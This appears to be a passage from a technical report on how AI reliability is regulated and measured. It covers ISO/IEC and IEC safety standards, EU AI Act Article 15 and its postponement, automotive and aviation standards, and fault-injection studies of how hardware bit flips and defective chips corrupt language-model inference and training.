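Unlike these documents, a draft on neural networks, ISO/IEC's *Methodology for the use of statistical methods* (2025), specifies when to measure again. It is the third part of the robustness series ISO/IEC 24029, and national bodies had until 27 April 2026 to vote on it, according to ETUC. The draft contains both requirements, which ISO drafts mark with "shall", and recommendations, which they mark with "should".

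Before they build a model, developers have to write down which disturbances the network should withstand, such as changes of light for a camera that works in daylight, and how large a drop in performance they will accept. Later checks use these thresholds.

Deployment can change a network's behaviour even without retraining. Engineers often convert the weights to a less precise number format so that the network runs faster on a particular chip, and a compiler may rearrange the arithmetic. The order of operations can change the result because computers round each intermediate value. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. The draft recommends a statistical test of whether the converted network still meets its thresholds. This test must account for both the new number format and the new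 order of operations wherever they apply. The compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025 shows why a network should also be tested again after a change in the surrounding software.

During operation, the operator must regularly collect data that represent actual use and test the network against the original thresholds. The draft leaves the frequency to the risk assessment, with more frequent checks for high-risk applications. If a network keeps learning while in use, the operator must test each updated version on both the old and the new data and keep the results. Testing on the old data would reveal whether the network has lost an earlier ability.

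Such a check can reveal a rise in a system's error rate caused by a change in its operational profile. In one of the draft's examples, developers validate a speech recogniser on equal numbers of men and women, but 80% of the speakers in use are men. If it misunderstands 6% of sentences from men and 2% from women, its error rate rises from 4% to 5.2%. The draft classifies this as a robustness concern.

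Re-evaluation, such as a midlife review, is the most demanding stage. The evaluator must repeat the original validation and the checks from operation, and document how the network and its domain have changed. The draft also recommends using new data that represent the current domain, and doing a final assessment when the network is retired to help whoever designs its successor.

These requirements would have only partly helped the insurer. Its neural network was working normally, but the service was giving it faulty documents. Testing the network with a fixed set of questions and documents would have found nothing wrong. The insurer would have had to run the checks on the complete service.

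### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The standards above are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act makes some of the same requirements mandatory, but only for high-risk systems. These are systems for certain sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or biometric identification, and safety components of products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the laws in Annex I. A program that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, but a service that only answers questions about insurance policies probably would not be.

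The main provision is *Article 15* of the AI Act, which requires developers to design high-risk systems that reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. The article does not use the word "reliability", but consistent performance over a lifetime is close to what engineers mean by it. A system whose accuracy drifts below the appropriate level after launch would not comply.

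The article also requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment, and developers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. Robustness may come from "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". The word "may" means that redundancy, such as a second server, is an optional way to comply. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later operations.

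Providers must state the system's level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 15 does not require them to state a failure rate, an availability figure or the result of a fault-injection test. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system can therefore read how accurate it is, but would have to ask separately how often it stops working.

"Appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" are also hard to test. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a system's robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand, and where it operates. The Act does not specify these, perhaps inevitably, since one number could hardly suit both a recruitment tool and a heart monitor. Article 15 does direct the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

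Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026 that amends the AI Act, postponed it and the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Under the original schedule, every rule in the Act would have applied by August 2027. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm White & Case, reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. For machinery, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

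Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A recruitment program sold in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without having to meet the requirement of lifelong consistency. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

### The missing European standard

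The European Parliament and Council give the late preparation of standards as one reason for the delay. A developer who follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the law, according to a recital in the amendment's official text on EUR-Lex. Without such a standard, each developer has to work out what "appropriate" means and defend that interpretation to a regulator.

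CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing the standards for the AI Act. Until early 2026, the planned standard for Article 15 was prEN 18229-2, *Accuracy and robustness* ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). According to ETUC, the working group had reviewed the last objections to its draft at the end of January and was about to send it to the Commission. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a record at the Serbian standards institute (ISS), describes general requirements for all sectors and a method for adapting them to particular applications. *Lost in Vagueness* had criticised the planned standards for lacking the technical options that developers would need for such adaptation.

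The committee has since divided the work. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed prEN 18229-2 under the title *Transparency* and included no draft on accuracy or robustness. Accuracy has moved to a new Part 4, listed as prEN 18229-4 in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and robustness has moved to a Part 5. DIN, the German standards institute, opened its projects for both on 4 August 2026, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* and its record for robustness. Neither record includes a draft so far.

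Readers can easily pick up the wrong document. DIN still lists Part 2 as *Accuracy and robustness*, with a draft dated January 2027, but the summary in the listing describes transparency. The non-binding robustness guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, also names prEN 18229-2 under its old title as a key reference. A developer who follows the guide and obtains the current draft will find requirements on transparency.

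The timeline of the quality management standard EN 18286 suggests how long the robustness part might take. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that the public enquiry on EN 18286 would open within weeks. The two organisations had decided to skip the final vote on any AI Act standard that passed its enquiry, and to leave the comments for the next version. EN 18286 failed its enquiry, which drew 1,288 comments, so it still had to go to a formal vote. It appears as a published standard in the Portail Qualité list of July 2026, about nine months after the announcement. At that pace, the enquiry on robustness would have to open by about March 2027 for the standard to be ready when Article 15 starts to apply that December, and the EU would still have to list it in the Official Journal.

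## Can safety standards for machines be applied to neural networks?

Europe's standard on AI robustness is still unwritten, but industries whose machines can injure people have had detailed rules on faults since the 1990s. Many of these rules build on IEC 61508, which first appeared in 1998. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, lists related standards for process plants, railways and cars. These standards all deal with safety functions, which bring a machine to a safe state or keep it there when something hazardous happens. For example, a safety function may stop a metal press when a hand reaches into it.

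### A failure rate for hardware, prescribed methods for software

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SIL). Engineers assign a level to each safety function after analysing how much the function has to reduce the risk. The level limits how often the function may fail dangerously, for example by not acting when it should. The limit is per hour for functions that run continuously or are needed at least once a year on average, and per demand for functions that are needed less often.

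| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them for one unit in constant use | Probability of failure per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

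These limits apply to one unit, so a large fleet can still have many failures. A million units that each run for 300 hours a year at the upper limit of SIL 3 would have about 30 dangerous failures a year. The draft third edition of the standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), explains that the scale stops at 10⁻⁹ because IEC does not expect relatively complex systems to do better at present.

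Engineers calculate the rate of random hardware failures from component data, accounting for self-tests and spare channels. IEC accepts that the probability of failure from design faults generally can't be quantified, so the standard controls these faults through the development process. Under IEC's 2025 draft of the software part, developers write a specification of the safety requirements, test each module and then the integrated program, and select further techniques from an annex. Lundteigen explains that the requirements become more numerous and stricter as the level rises.

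IEC lets developers claim that a function achieves its target failure rate if they meet all the requirements. A program in a SIL 3 function is therefore assigned a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour or lower by convention. This convention is based on industrial experience with the prescribed methods and doesn't require anyone to measure the rate.

Until the 1980s, safety functions ran on electromechanical relays. Lundteigen recalls that engineers objected to replacing them with programmable controllers because software was less transparent than relays and harder to verify, its faults could stay hidden for years, and the methods for developing it were immature. People now raise much the same objections to neural networks. IEC 61508 addressed the objections to software by requiring developers to specify what the program should do and then check that it does it, which works only if someone can write the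 specification.

### Why a trained model doesn't fit

The hardware rules apply to neural networks with little change. A chip that runs a network can fail at random like any other chip, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, refers engineers to the existing lists of hardware fault types. India has adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Much of the software around the model also fits the existing rules, because programmers can review a library for matrix arithmetic like any other code.

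Safety standards for machines do not fit the trained model itself. Suppose a metal press has a light curtain, a row of beams in front of the opening. Its specification might require the press to stop within 50 milliseconds when anything breaks a beam, and a reviewer could find the lines of code that do this and test them. If a camera and a neural network replace the light curtain, the developers supply thousands of images labelled "hand" or "no hand". According to TR 5469, the choice of training data and loss function (the score that training minimises) replaces a specification. A reviewer then has no individual requirements to trace to the model's behaviour.

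Developers also cannot verify the network's protections one at a time. In ordinary safety software, each identified risk has its own countermeasure, and engineers usually design the countermeasures not to interfere with each other. But if the network misses gloved hands and the developers add pictures of gloves to the training data, retraining may change how well it recognises bare hands. Tests based on the structure of the software are also less useful for a network, because its neurons don't correspond to the cases that its designers distinguished. The branches of an ordinary program roughly do, so testing every branch covers those cases.

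### Classes of technology and levels of use

TR 5469 notes that some international standards forbid AI in safety functions. The report is more permissive. It classifies AI by how far existing safety standards can cover the technology and by its role in the machine.

The report sorts AI technology into three classes by how well existing safety standards cover it. Existing standards are sufficient for class I, which can include a simple linear formula whose coefficients an engineer has set by hand. They cover only part of what class II needs, but developers can identify additional methods for the rest. For class III, the committee knew of no adequate methods when it published the report. Deep learning models usually belong to class II or III.

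The role of the AI determines its usage level. The examples for the press are hypothetical.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety system and can make its decisions | A network decides when to stop the press |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A network diagnoses a worn sensor |
| B1 | Helps to develop a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the code that stops the press |
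| B2 | Helps in development, with no automated decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A network feeds in metal sheets, and its jams make people reach into the press |
| D | Is outside the safety function and isolated from it | A network counts finished parts on a separate computer |

Class III technology is acceptable only at level D. At all other levels, training must end before the system goes into use, so a safety function cannot keep learning on the factory floor.

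The definition of class II is partly circular. A network belongs to it if someone can identify methods that make the network safe enough, which is what the developer of a new system wants to find out. Two assessors could reasonably put the same hand detector into different classes.

For class II, TR 5469 suggests building the missing evidence from the test data. The developers check whether the data contain every dangerous scenario from the risk analysis, cover the reasonable variations of each, and are large and diverse enough. They also check that the network gives stable answers for inputs that a person would group together. For the press, the data would need to include pictures of gloves and long sleeves and pictures taken through an oily lens, and the network would need to give the same answer when a hand moves slightly. These checks replace part of the missing specification, but they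 cannot reveal a scenario that nobody thought of.

Designers can also lower the usage level by giving the final decision to conventional technology. If a light curtain can always stop the press, a network that also watches for hands moves from level A1 to level C. However, simple limits may restrict a network so much that it behaves like the limiter, which leaves little reason to have the network.

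### From a technical report to requirements

TR 5469 is guidance, so nobody can comply with or violate it. The original edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), is still current, but ISO/IEC is preparing TS 22440, a series with binding wording. Part 1 contains the requirements and is for use with existing safety standards, according to the project record, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 2 adds guidance, according to the proposal for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, and Part 3 adds worked examples. ISO/IEC's record for Part 3 shows that the comment period on the committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

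The new edition of IEC 61508 depends on this series. The 2025 IEC draft covers class I software by itself and class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It doesn't cover class III software, although a note allows integrity levels for the hardware that runs any of the three classes. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer running a class III model, even though the level would measure only how rarely the computer fails, not whether the model recognises a hand.

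The final votes on the general and software parts of the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's 2026 record. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, and the 2010 edition applies until the new one is published. If the new edition comes out before TS 22440 is complete, developers of class II systems will have to follow a standard that refers them to unfinished requirements.

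### A car that fails to brake

The car industry has separate standards for parts that break and for systems that work as built but aren't good enough. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers what it calls functional insufficiencies in systems that need sensors and algorithms to interpret their surroundings. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), published that December as the first edition of the specification PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. ISO states that its scope includes random hardware errors, systematic errors and inadequate outputs. All three can occur in an emergency brake that uses a camera and a neural network to detect pedestrians.

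Suppose a bit flips in the memory of the chip that runs a car's neural network while the car is moving. The network's score for a pedestrian drops sharply, and the car doesn't brake. This is a random hardware failure, so ISO 26262 applies, with the adaptations for AI in PAS 8800. The manufacturer needs evidence about how often the chip fails and how many of its faults the built-in checks detect.

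In another car, a software bug passes an old camera image to the network whenever two images arrive in the wrong order. The old image doesn't show the pedestrian. ISO 26262 applies here too, but through its rules on development, because every car with this program has the same bug. PAS 8800 has a separate clause on how far developers can trust the tools they use to build or train the network, since those tools can also have bugs.

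In a third car the chip and the program both work correctly, but the network fails to recognise a person pushing a bicycle at night. ISO 21448 treats this as a functional insufficiency, and PAS 8800 adds guidance on the learned component. The manufacturer has to identify the conditions in which the network misses people, then retrain it or restrict where the brake relies on it.

After a crash, investigators could replay the recorded images on a car with working hardware. If that car brakes, the cause was likely a temporary hardware fault, although a bug that depends on exact timing may also fail to reappear. If it doesn't brake, they can feed the images directly to the network in the right order. The fault is probably in the surrounding program if the network detects correctly, and in the network itself if it misses again.

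The boundary between the standards is less clear if the network missed the person because someone had labelled such pictures "bicycle" in the training data. The label is a development mistake, like a bug, but it limits what the network can recognise. IEC 61508 would class both bugs and recognition limits as systematic failures, since only a change to the design or the procedures, such as retraining, would remove the cause. PAS 8800 makes the choice between standards less important because it covers both, and it includes guidance on checking and maintaining datasets.

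PAS 8800 sets few fixed requirements for the product. ISO considers detailed requirements impossible because the uses of AI in cars vary widely and the technology changes quickly. Instead, each manufacturer writes its own argument that the system is safe, supports it with evidence, and re-evaluates it while the cars are on the road. This approach suits unusual designs better than a checklist would, but it makes manufacturers' safety claims harder to compare.

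### Aviation is still waiting

Aircraft certification relies on tracing requirements down to lines of code, so it has the same problem with trained models. Regulators and manufacturers have a reason to solve it, because machine learning could help with tasks that conventional engineering cannot readily solve, such as perception in poor visibility (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025, *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*).

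A joint committee of two aerospace standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, formed in 2019, is writing a standard for the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that use machine learning. The standard will be numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. The committee put a draft out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), and slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) from the same month gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In early December 2026 the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. A separate report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027.

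Many neural networks are deterministic once training ends, as both Pai and TR 5469 observe. EUROCAE's description of AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other aircraft software, is therefore misleading for these networks.

### Can a learned function have a failure rate?

TR 5469 supports numerical claims about failure rates. When a learned function cannot be proven safe, developers derive its target failure rate from the target for the whole system, then choose the size of the test set based on that rate and the confidence they want. The result is a confidence interval on the error rate, with no hard upper bound, and it holds only if the test data are similar enough to the inputs in use. Kläs and colleagues also support numerical claims.

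IEC's position on systematic failures supports Khlaaf, who considers such figures infeasible and a distraction. If a missed pedestrian is a systematic failure, an assessor who follows IEC 61508 has no reason to accept a measured rate for it. But the same objection applies to ordinary software, which still gets a failure rate by convention when its developers use the prescribed methods. Neural networks do not yet have methods with a comparable record, so without measurements, a claim about a network's failure rate would be based on neither data nor experience.

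Stricter reliability claims are harder to support by measurement. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If the network wrongly saw a pedestrian in one image out of 10,000, and a single image could trigger the brake, the car would brake unnecessarily about 11 times an hour. Cars follow ISO 26262 rather than IEC's table, but the table's upper limit for SIL 3, 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, gives a sense of scale. To keep false braking below that limit, the network could make only one such mistake in about a trillion images. No test set is nearly that large, so designers have to add other safeguards, such as requiring several detections in a row.

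The rate of missed pedestrians is easier to test. If a car needs the emergency brake less than once a year, the limit is set per demand, and SIL 1 allows up to one miss in ten. Testers can check whether a system meets this limit with recorded and staged encounters, as long as these resemble real ones.

The choice of test data can also distort the measured failure rate. TR 5469 recommends over-representing events that are rare but serious. Suppose 1% of real encounters with pedestrians happen at night, but half of those in the test set do, and the network misses 2% of pedestrians at night and 0.1% by day. The miss rate is 1.05% in the test but only about 0.12% on the road, so the tester has to reweight the results before claiming a failure rate. Even the correct figure of 0.12% doesn't show that the network is 20 times as likely to miss someone at night. Khlaaf fears that a single number will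 obscure this sort of design problem, which separate rates for day and night would reveal.

A measured rate is therefore useful evidence at the lower integrity levels if it is reported with its confidence interval and the mix of inputs it was measured on. It cannot replace the work on scenarios and data, and testing the network alone will not supply such a rate for the higher levels. TR 5469 is inconsistent about how much a measured rate can justify. It suggests considering statistical evidence when justifying class III technology, but its classification table accepts class III only where the AI has no effect on the safety function.

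## What does a hardware fault do to a neural network's output?

A chip's failure rate is not enough to predict how often a neural network running on it will give wrong answers, because many hardware faults change no answers, while a single fault can make thousands wrong.

Some faults are transient, as when radiation or a dip in voltage flips a bit once without damaging the chip. Others are permanent defects, which *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar et al., 2026) attributes to flaws that factory tests missed, weak parts that fail early, and wear. A defect may leave one wire in an arithmetic unit stuck at 0 or 1, so the unit miscalculates whenever the wire should carry the other value. A defect may instead slow a signal down, so the unit makes errors only under certain temperatures, voltages or workloads.

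A fault that does have an effect may make the program crash or hang. If the program keeps running, the model may produce visibly broken text, such as one word repeated over and over, or a fluent answer with a wrong number in it. Both are silent data corruption, since the hardware reports no error, but a reader will notice only the broken text.

Studies differ in what they count as corruption. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts any change in the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a language model produces. By that rule, "It is 12" in place of "The answer is 12" is a corruption, but a study that checks only the final answer would record no effect.

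### What one flipped bit does to a number

The bfloat16 format has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. If E is the stored exponent and F the stored fraction, both read as whole numbers, then for ordinary values

value = ± 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128).

The weight 0.5 has E = 126 and F = 0. The table shows what happens to it when any one of six bits flips:

| Flipped bit | E | F | New value |
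|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 126 | 1 | 0.5039 |
| Highest fraction bit | 126 | 64 | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | 126 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 127 | 0 | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 62 | 0 | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 254 | 0 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Only the last of these is catastrophic. Any weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in its highest exponent bit, and flipping that bit adds 128 to E. For a weight of 1, E becomes 255, which the format reserves for infinity and "not a number" (NaN).

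Other formats limit the damage. Float16 has only five exponent bits, so the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768. An 8-bit integer format has no exponent, and if it stores weights in steps of 1/128, flipping the top bit turns 0.5 into −0.5.

Experiments on running models agree with this arithmetic. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) found that, among floating-point formats, Qwen2.5-7B withstood faults best in float16 and worst in bfloat16. Versions with 4-bit and 8-bit integer weights kept nearly all of their accuracy. *Not All Errors Are Equal* gives the same ranking. In its test of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on yes/no questions, flipping the highest exponent bit of a float16 value cut accuracy to 62.79%, while flipping any other bit left it above 80%.

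### How a fault-injection experiment works

Natural faults are too rare to study by waiting for them, so researchers cause them deliberately. Jiao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *PVF*, set out a procedure that they used at Meta. In outline, an experiment runs as follows:

1. Choose a fault model, such as one random bit flip, and a location, such as the weights of one layer.
2. Run the model without a fault and save the output. For a language model, this means switching off random word choice, so that any later difference comes from the fault.
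3. Flip the bit and run the same input again.
4. Compare the two outputs and record whether the fault changed the result.
5. Restore the bit, then repeat with other random bits and inputs.
6. Divide the number of changed results, D, by the number of injections, N.

The share p = D/N is an estimate, and its approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N).

If 50 of 1,000 injections change the output, the share is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6% to 6.4%. Narrowing the margin of error to 0.1 percentage points would take about 180,000 injections. *TreeFI* (2026) spreads injections over groups of similar values within each layer and bit position, and sets the total number to reach a given margin. More injections can't correct the error from an unrealistic fault model, and the interval doesn't include that error.

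PyTorchFI is a common tool for step 3. It works through hooks, functions that PyTorch calls whenever a layer runs. *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022) explains that the tool keeps a list of locations, and the hook corrupts the values there as the network runs. An extension described in *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) lets users configure whole campaigns and also checks for infinities and NaNs.

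Hooks are fast, but they change only the network's numbers, so they miss other faults, such as a damaged memory address that crashes the program. Chai and colleagues therefore use a tool called NVBitFI to flip bits in the operands of individual chip instructions. Simulating the chip's circuits is even more accurate, but far too slow for a whole language model.

### Meta's vulnerability factor

Jiao and colleagues call the share D/N the parameter vulnerability factor (PVF) when D counts only correct outputs that became incorrect. They adapted it from a similar measure for processors. Meta, for its own AI chip, used PVF to decide which parts of a model most needed protection.

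Researchers injected a million faults into each part of a recommendation model that predicts clicks. Single bit flips in the layers nearest the output spoiled 0.4% of predictions. In most of the embedding tables, which store a row of numbers for each category of user or item, the figure was below 0.0001%. Each prediction reads only a few rows, so most flips in these tables don't affect it.

The PVF applies once a fault has already hit the part in question. In LeNet, a small and much older network that recognises handwritten digits, the first layer had the highest PVF. But it has only 150 weights, against 2,400 in the second layer, so random radiation would hit the second layer 16 times as often. To find out which layer causes more failures, a designer has to multiply each layer's PVF by the number of bits exposed.

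Sun and colleagues point out that much of the belief that neural networks tolerate random bit flips comes from classifiers like LeNet. A classifier picks one label from a short list, and a small change in the scores rarely changes which label scores highest. A language model makes a choice like this for every token it generates, and each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next choice.

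### Which faults hurt language models most?

Sun and colleagues injected more than 13 million faults, mainly into versions of Llama, Qwen and Falcon with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each run had one fault, which flipped either one or two bits in a calculated value or two bits in a stored weight. They left out single-bit flips in weights because error-correcting memory repairs those.

Scores fell by an average of 2.28% relative to fault-free runs. The drop was 1.65% on multiple-choice tests and 3.2% on tasks that required writing text. The largest drop, 13.09%, came from damaged weights in Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school maths problems. These figures come only from runs with a fault, so they are not failure rates for normal operation. They also understate how many answers changed, because a fault occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one. On one test of truthfulness, scores rose noticeably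 after faults in calculations.

Damaged weights did more harm than miscalculated values because the model uses the same weights for every token, so one bad weight puts an error into every token's representation. A single miscalculated value at first affects only one token, and the next normalisation step, which rescales the numbers, can often remove the error. On the maths problems, damaged weights led to broken text in 13.28% of outputs, compared with about 1% for miscalculations. Most of the other wrong outputs were fluent.

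Model size made no clear difference between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, but the position of the fault mattered. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, miscalculations in the last three or four blocks of layers did the most damage, presumably because few layers remained to absorb the error. Within the last block, the most sensitive layer was one that compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one. The recommendation model was also most vulnerable to faults near its output, but LeNet was most vulnerable at its input, so the pattern doesn't hold for all networks.

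Some models send each token to a few specialised blocks, called experts, and the small router that chooses the experts is another weak point. Sun and colleagues put faults into the routers of one such model during translation. The faults changed the choice of experts in 78.6% of runs, and 47.4% of those runs produced at least one different token.

### How an error spreads from token to token

A language model first processes the prompt, then produces the first token of its answer, then the rest one by one. *Not All Errors Are Equal* compares faults at these stages. Phi-3.5-mini answered 84% of the yes/no questions correctly without faults. A miscalculation during the first token lowered this to 79.35%, while a miscalculation during a later token had no effect. This difference is partly due to the test, which scored only the first token because it contained the yes/no answer.

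A weight fault does more damage when it begins at the first token, because early tokens influence the rest of the answer. In code-writing tests on three models, average accuracy fell from 42.43% to 37.43% when the fault began at the first token, but only to 41.85% when it began at a random later step.

A few later tokens matter just as much. For one maths problem, the researchers injected 100 faults at every fourth step from step 4 to step 64. At most steps the answer almost always stayed correct, but at two steps accuracy dropped by up to 10%. Those two steps probably produced tokens such as numbers in the calculation. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a fault turned a plus sign into a minus sign in the second step of a solution, and the final answer was wrong even though the hardware worked normally from then on.

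Writing out its reasoning can also help a model recover from an error. When Sun and colleagues injected miscalculations only during the reasoning, final accuracy barely changed, because the model sometimes recovered from a wrong token. Models told to give only the final number had no reasoning steps in which to recover.

The model also stores results for earlier tokens in its key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, bit flips in this cache lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, but the effect differed greatly between layers. Accuracy was 82.50% after faults in layer 8 and 73.33% after faults in layer 9.

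### What defective chips do to training

During training, an error can enter the weights and stay there. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* is unusual because it studied real defective hardware. A cloud provider lent 15 servers that had failed its tests by silently miscalculating. The study paired each one with a healthy server and trained identical models on both, using a compiler that fixes the order of every operation. This made healthy servers produce identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the defect.

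To see each error separately, the researchers first replaced each defective server's results with correct ones after every block of calculation. Three servers made no errors in this setting. On the worst server, 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong. Some wrong values differed from the correct value by more than 100 times its size.

They then corrected only the weights, after each training step. The errors in the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size. When they stopped correcting anything, the training loss (the model's prediction error) stayed almost identical to the healthy server's, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy server's.

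This drift was usually harmless. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, on six sets of questions. Most defective servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's, and their answers differed no more than shuffling the training data differently would cause. But on one defective server, the loss jumped near the end of training on a reading-comprehension set, and the finished model got every question wrong, while the healthy server's model got 90.79% right.

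Fifteen servers are too few to show how often this happens, so Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects in the circuits of an NVIDIA H100 chip, recorded more than 6,000 error patterns, and replayed them in 7,664 complete training runs. To make that many runs feasible, they used two small versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. The table gives the results for the smaller one. Quality counts as changed if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, moved by more than 1%. The unchanged share is what remains after the other outcomes.

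| Number format | Quality unchanged | Quality changed | Training crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Float16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| Bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8-bit floating point) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format and float16 as the least. They judge by how much perplexity varied among the finished models, and FP8 runs mostly either recovered or crashed. The table might suggest the opposite, because float16 has the largest share of unharmed runs, followed by bfloat16. This order matches the experiments on running models. An operator might still prefer FP8's crashes, because a crashed run can restart from a saved copy, while a silently damaged model may go into use.

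Defects that occurred in 1% of training steps or fewer had no measurable effect on perplexity. Even when a defect occurred at every step, the median float16 model was almost as good as one trained without defects, with a perplexity of 28.58 against 28.54. But at the 95th percentile, perplexity was 192.4, which indicates a very poor model. Perplexity also did not reflect all the damage, since larger models whose loss had returned to normal still did worse on two language tests.

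Where the error occurred mattered more than any check for invalid numbers. Errors in the weight gradients mostly faded, because training averages these gradients over all the chips (16 in this case). Errors in a layer's output spread before any averaging. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) narrows this down to the attention mechanism's query and key calculations, which determine how strongly earlier tokens influence the current one. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) also reports loss spikes and lasting drift in the weights, in Llama-type models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

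### Do random bit flips represent real defects?

Most experiments on running models flip one or two random bits. *ReaLM* (2025) gives a typical reason for focusing on brief errors in calculation, which is that permanent faults are fairly easy to detect and error-correcting memory deals with faults in memory. The 15 defective servers cast doubt on the claim that permanent faults are easy to detect. Some were healthy at first and began to fail the tests only after use in training, and one ran for 450 training steps before its model differed from the healthy server's.

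*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption by simulating the logic gates of an NVIDIA data-centre chip. The simulations fixed one wire at a time at 0 or 1 and ran 63 small programs, mostly additions and multiplications. They took over three million simulator-hours and produced about 600 million corrupted values.

Just over half of these values had become zero, 48% were wrong but valid numbers, and 1% were infinity or NaN. Among the values with flipped bits, fewer than 40% had a single flip. The exponent bits flipped least often. The errors formed regular patterns, for example at every 16th position in memory. A single fault in the control circuits often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of a whole processor block.

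Random single flips are therefore too severe in one respect, because they hit the catastrophic exponent bit as often as any other bit, and real defects seldom hit it. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) adds that when a flip occurs partway through a long sum, the later additions can mask its effect. But random flips are too mild in another respect, because each damages one value once, while a defective circuit can damage thousands of values and do so again in the next calculation. A single-flip experiment alone can't show which of these effects is larger.

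The simulation has limits too. Many of the zeros probably appeared because the output memory started as zeros and the faulty chip never wrote to it. In a real system, that memory might hold old data. Stuck wires also model radiation poorly, and random flips are more realistic. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that their bit flips may not match real error patterns, and they designed the PVF to work with any fault model. Single-flip results are much more useful for comparing layers and formats than for predicting how often a particular chip will corrupt an answer.

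### From a fault rate to a failure rate

To estimate how often users will see a corrupted output, an operator multiplies the raw fault rate by the share of faults that change the output and by the number of devices. With illustrative figures of 100 faults per billion device-hours, a 5% share and 10,000 devices,

(100 / 1,000,000,000) × 0.05 × 10,000 = 0.00005 corrupted outputs per hour,

or one about every 20,000 hours, which is 2.3 years. If the 5% came from 1,000 injections, its confidence interval alone stretches the result from about 16,000 to 27,000 hours.

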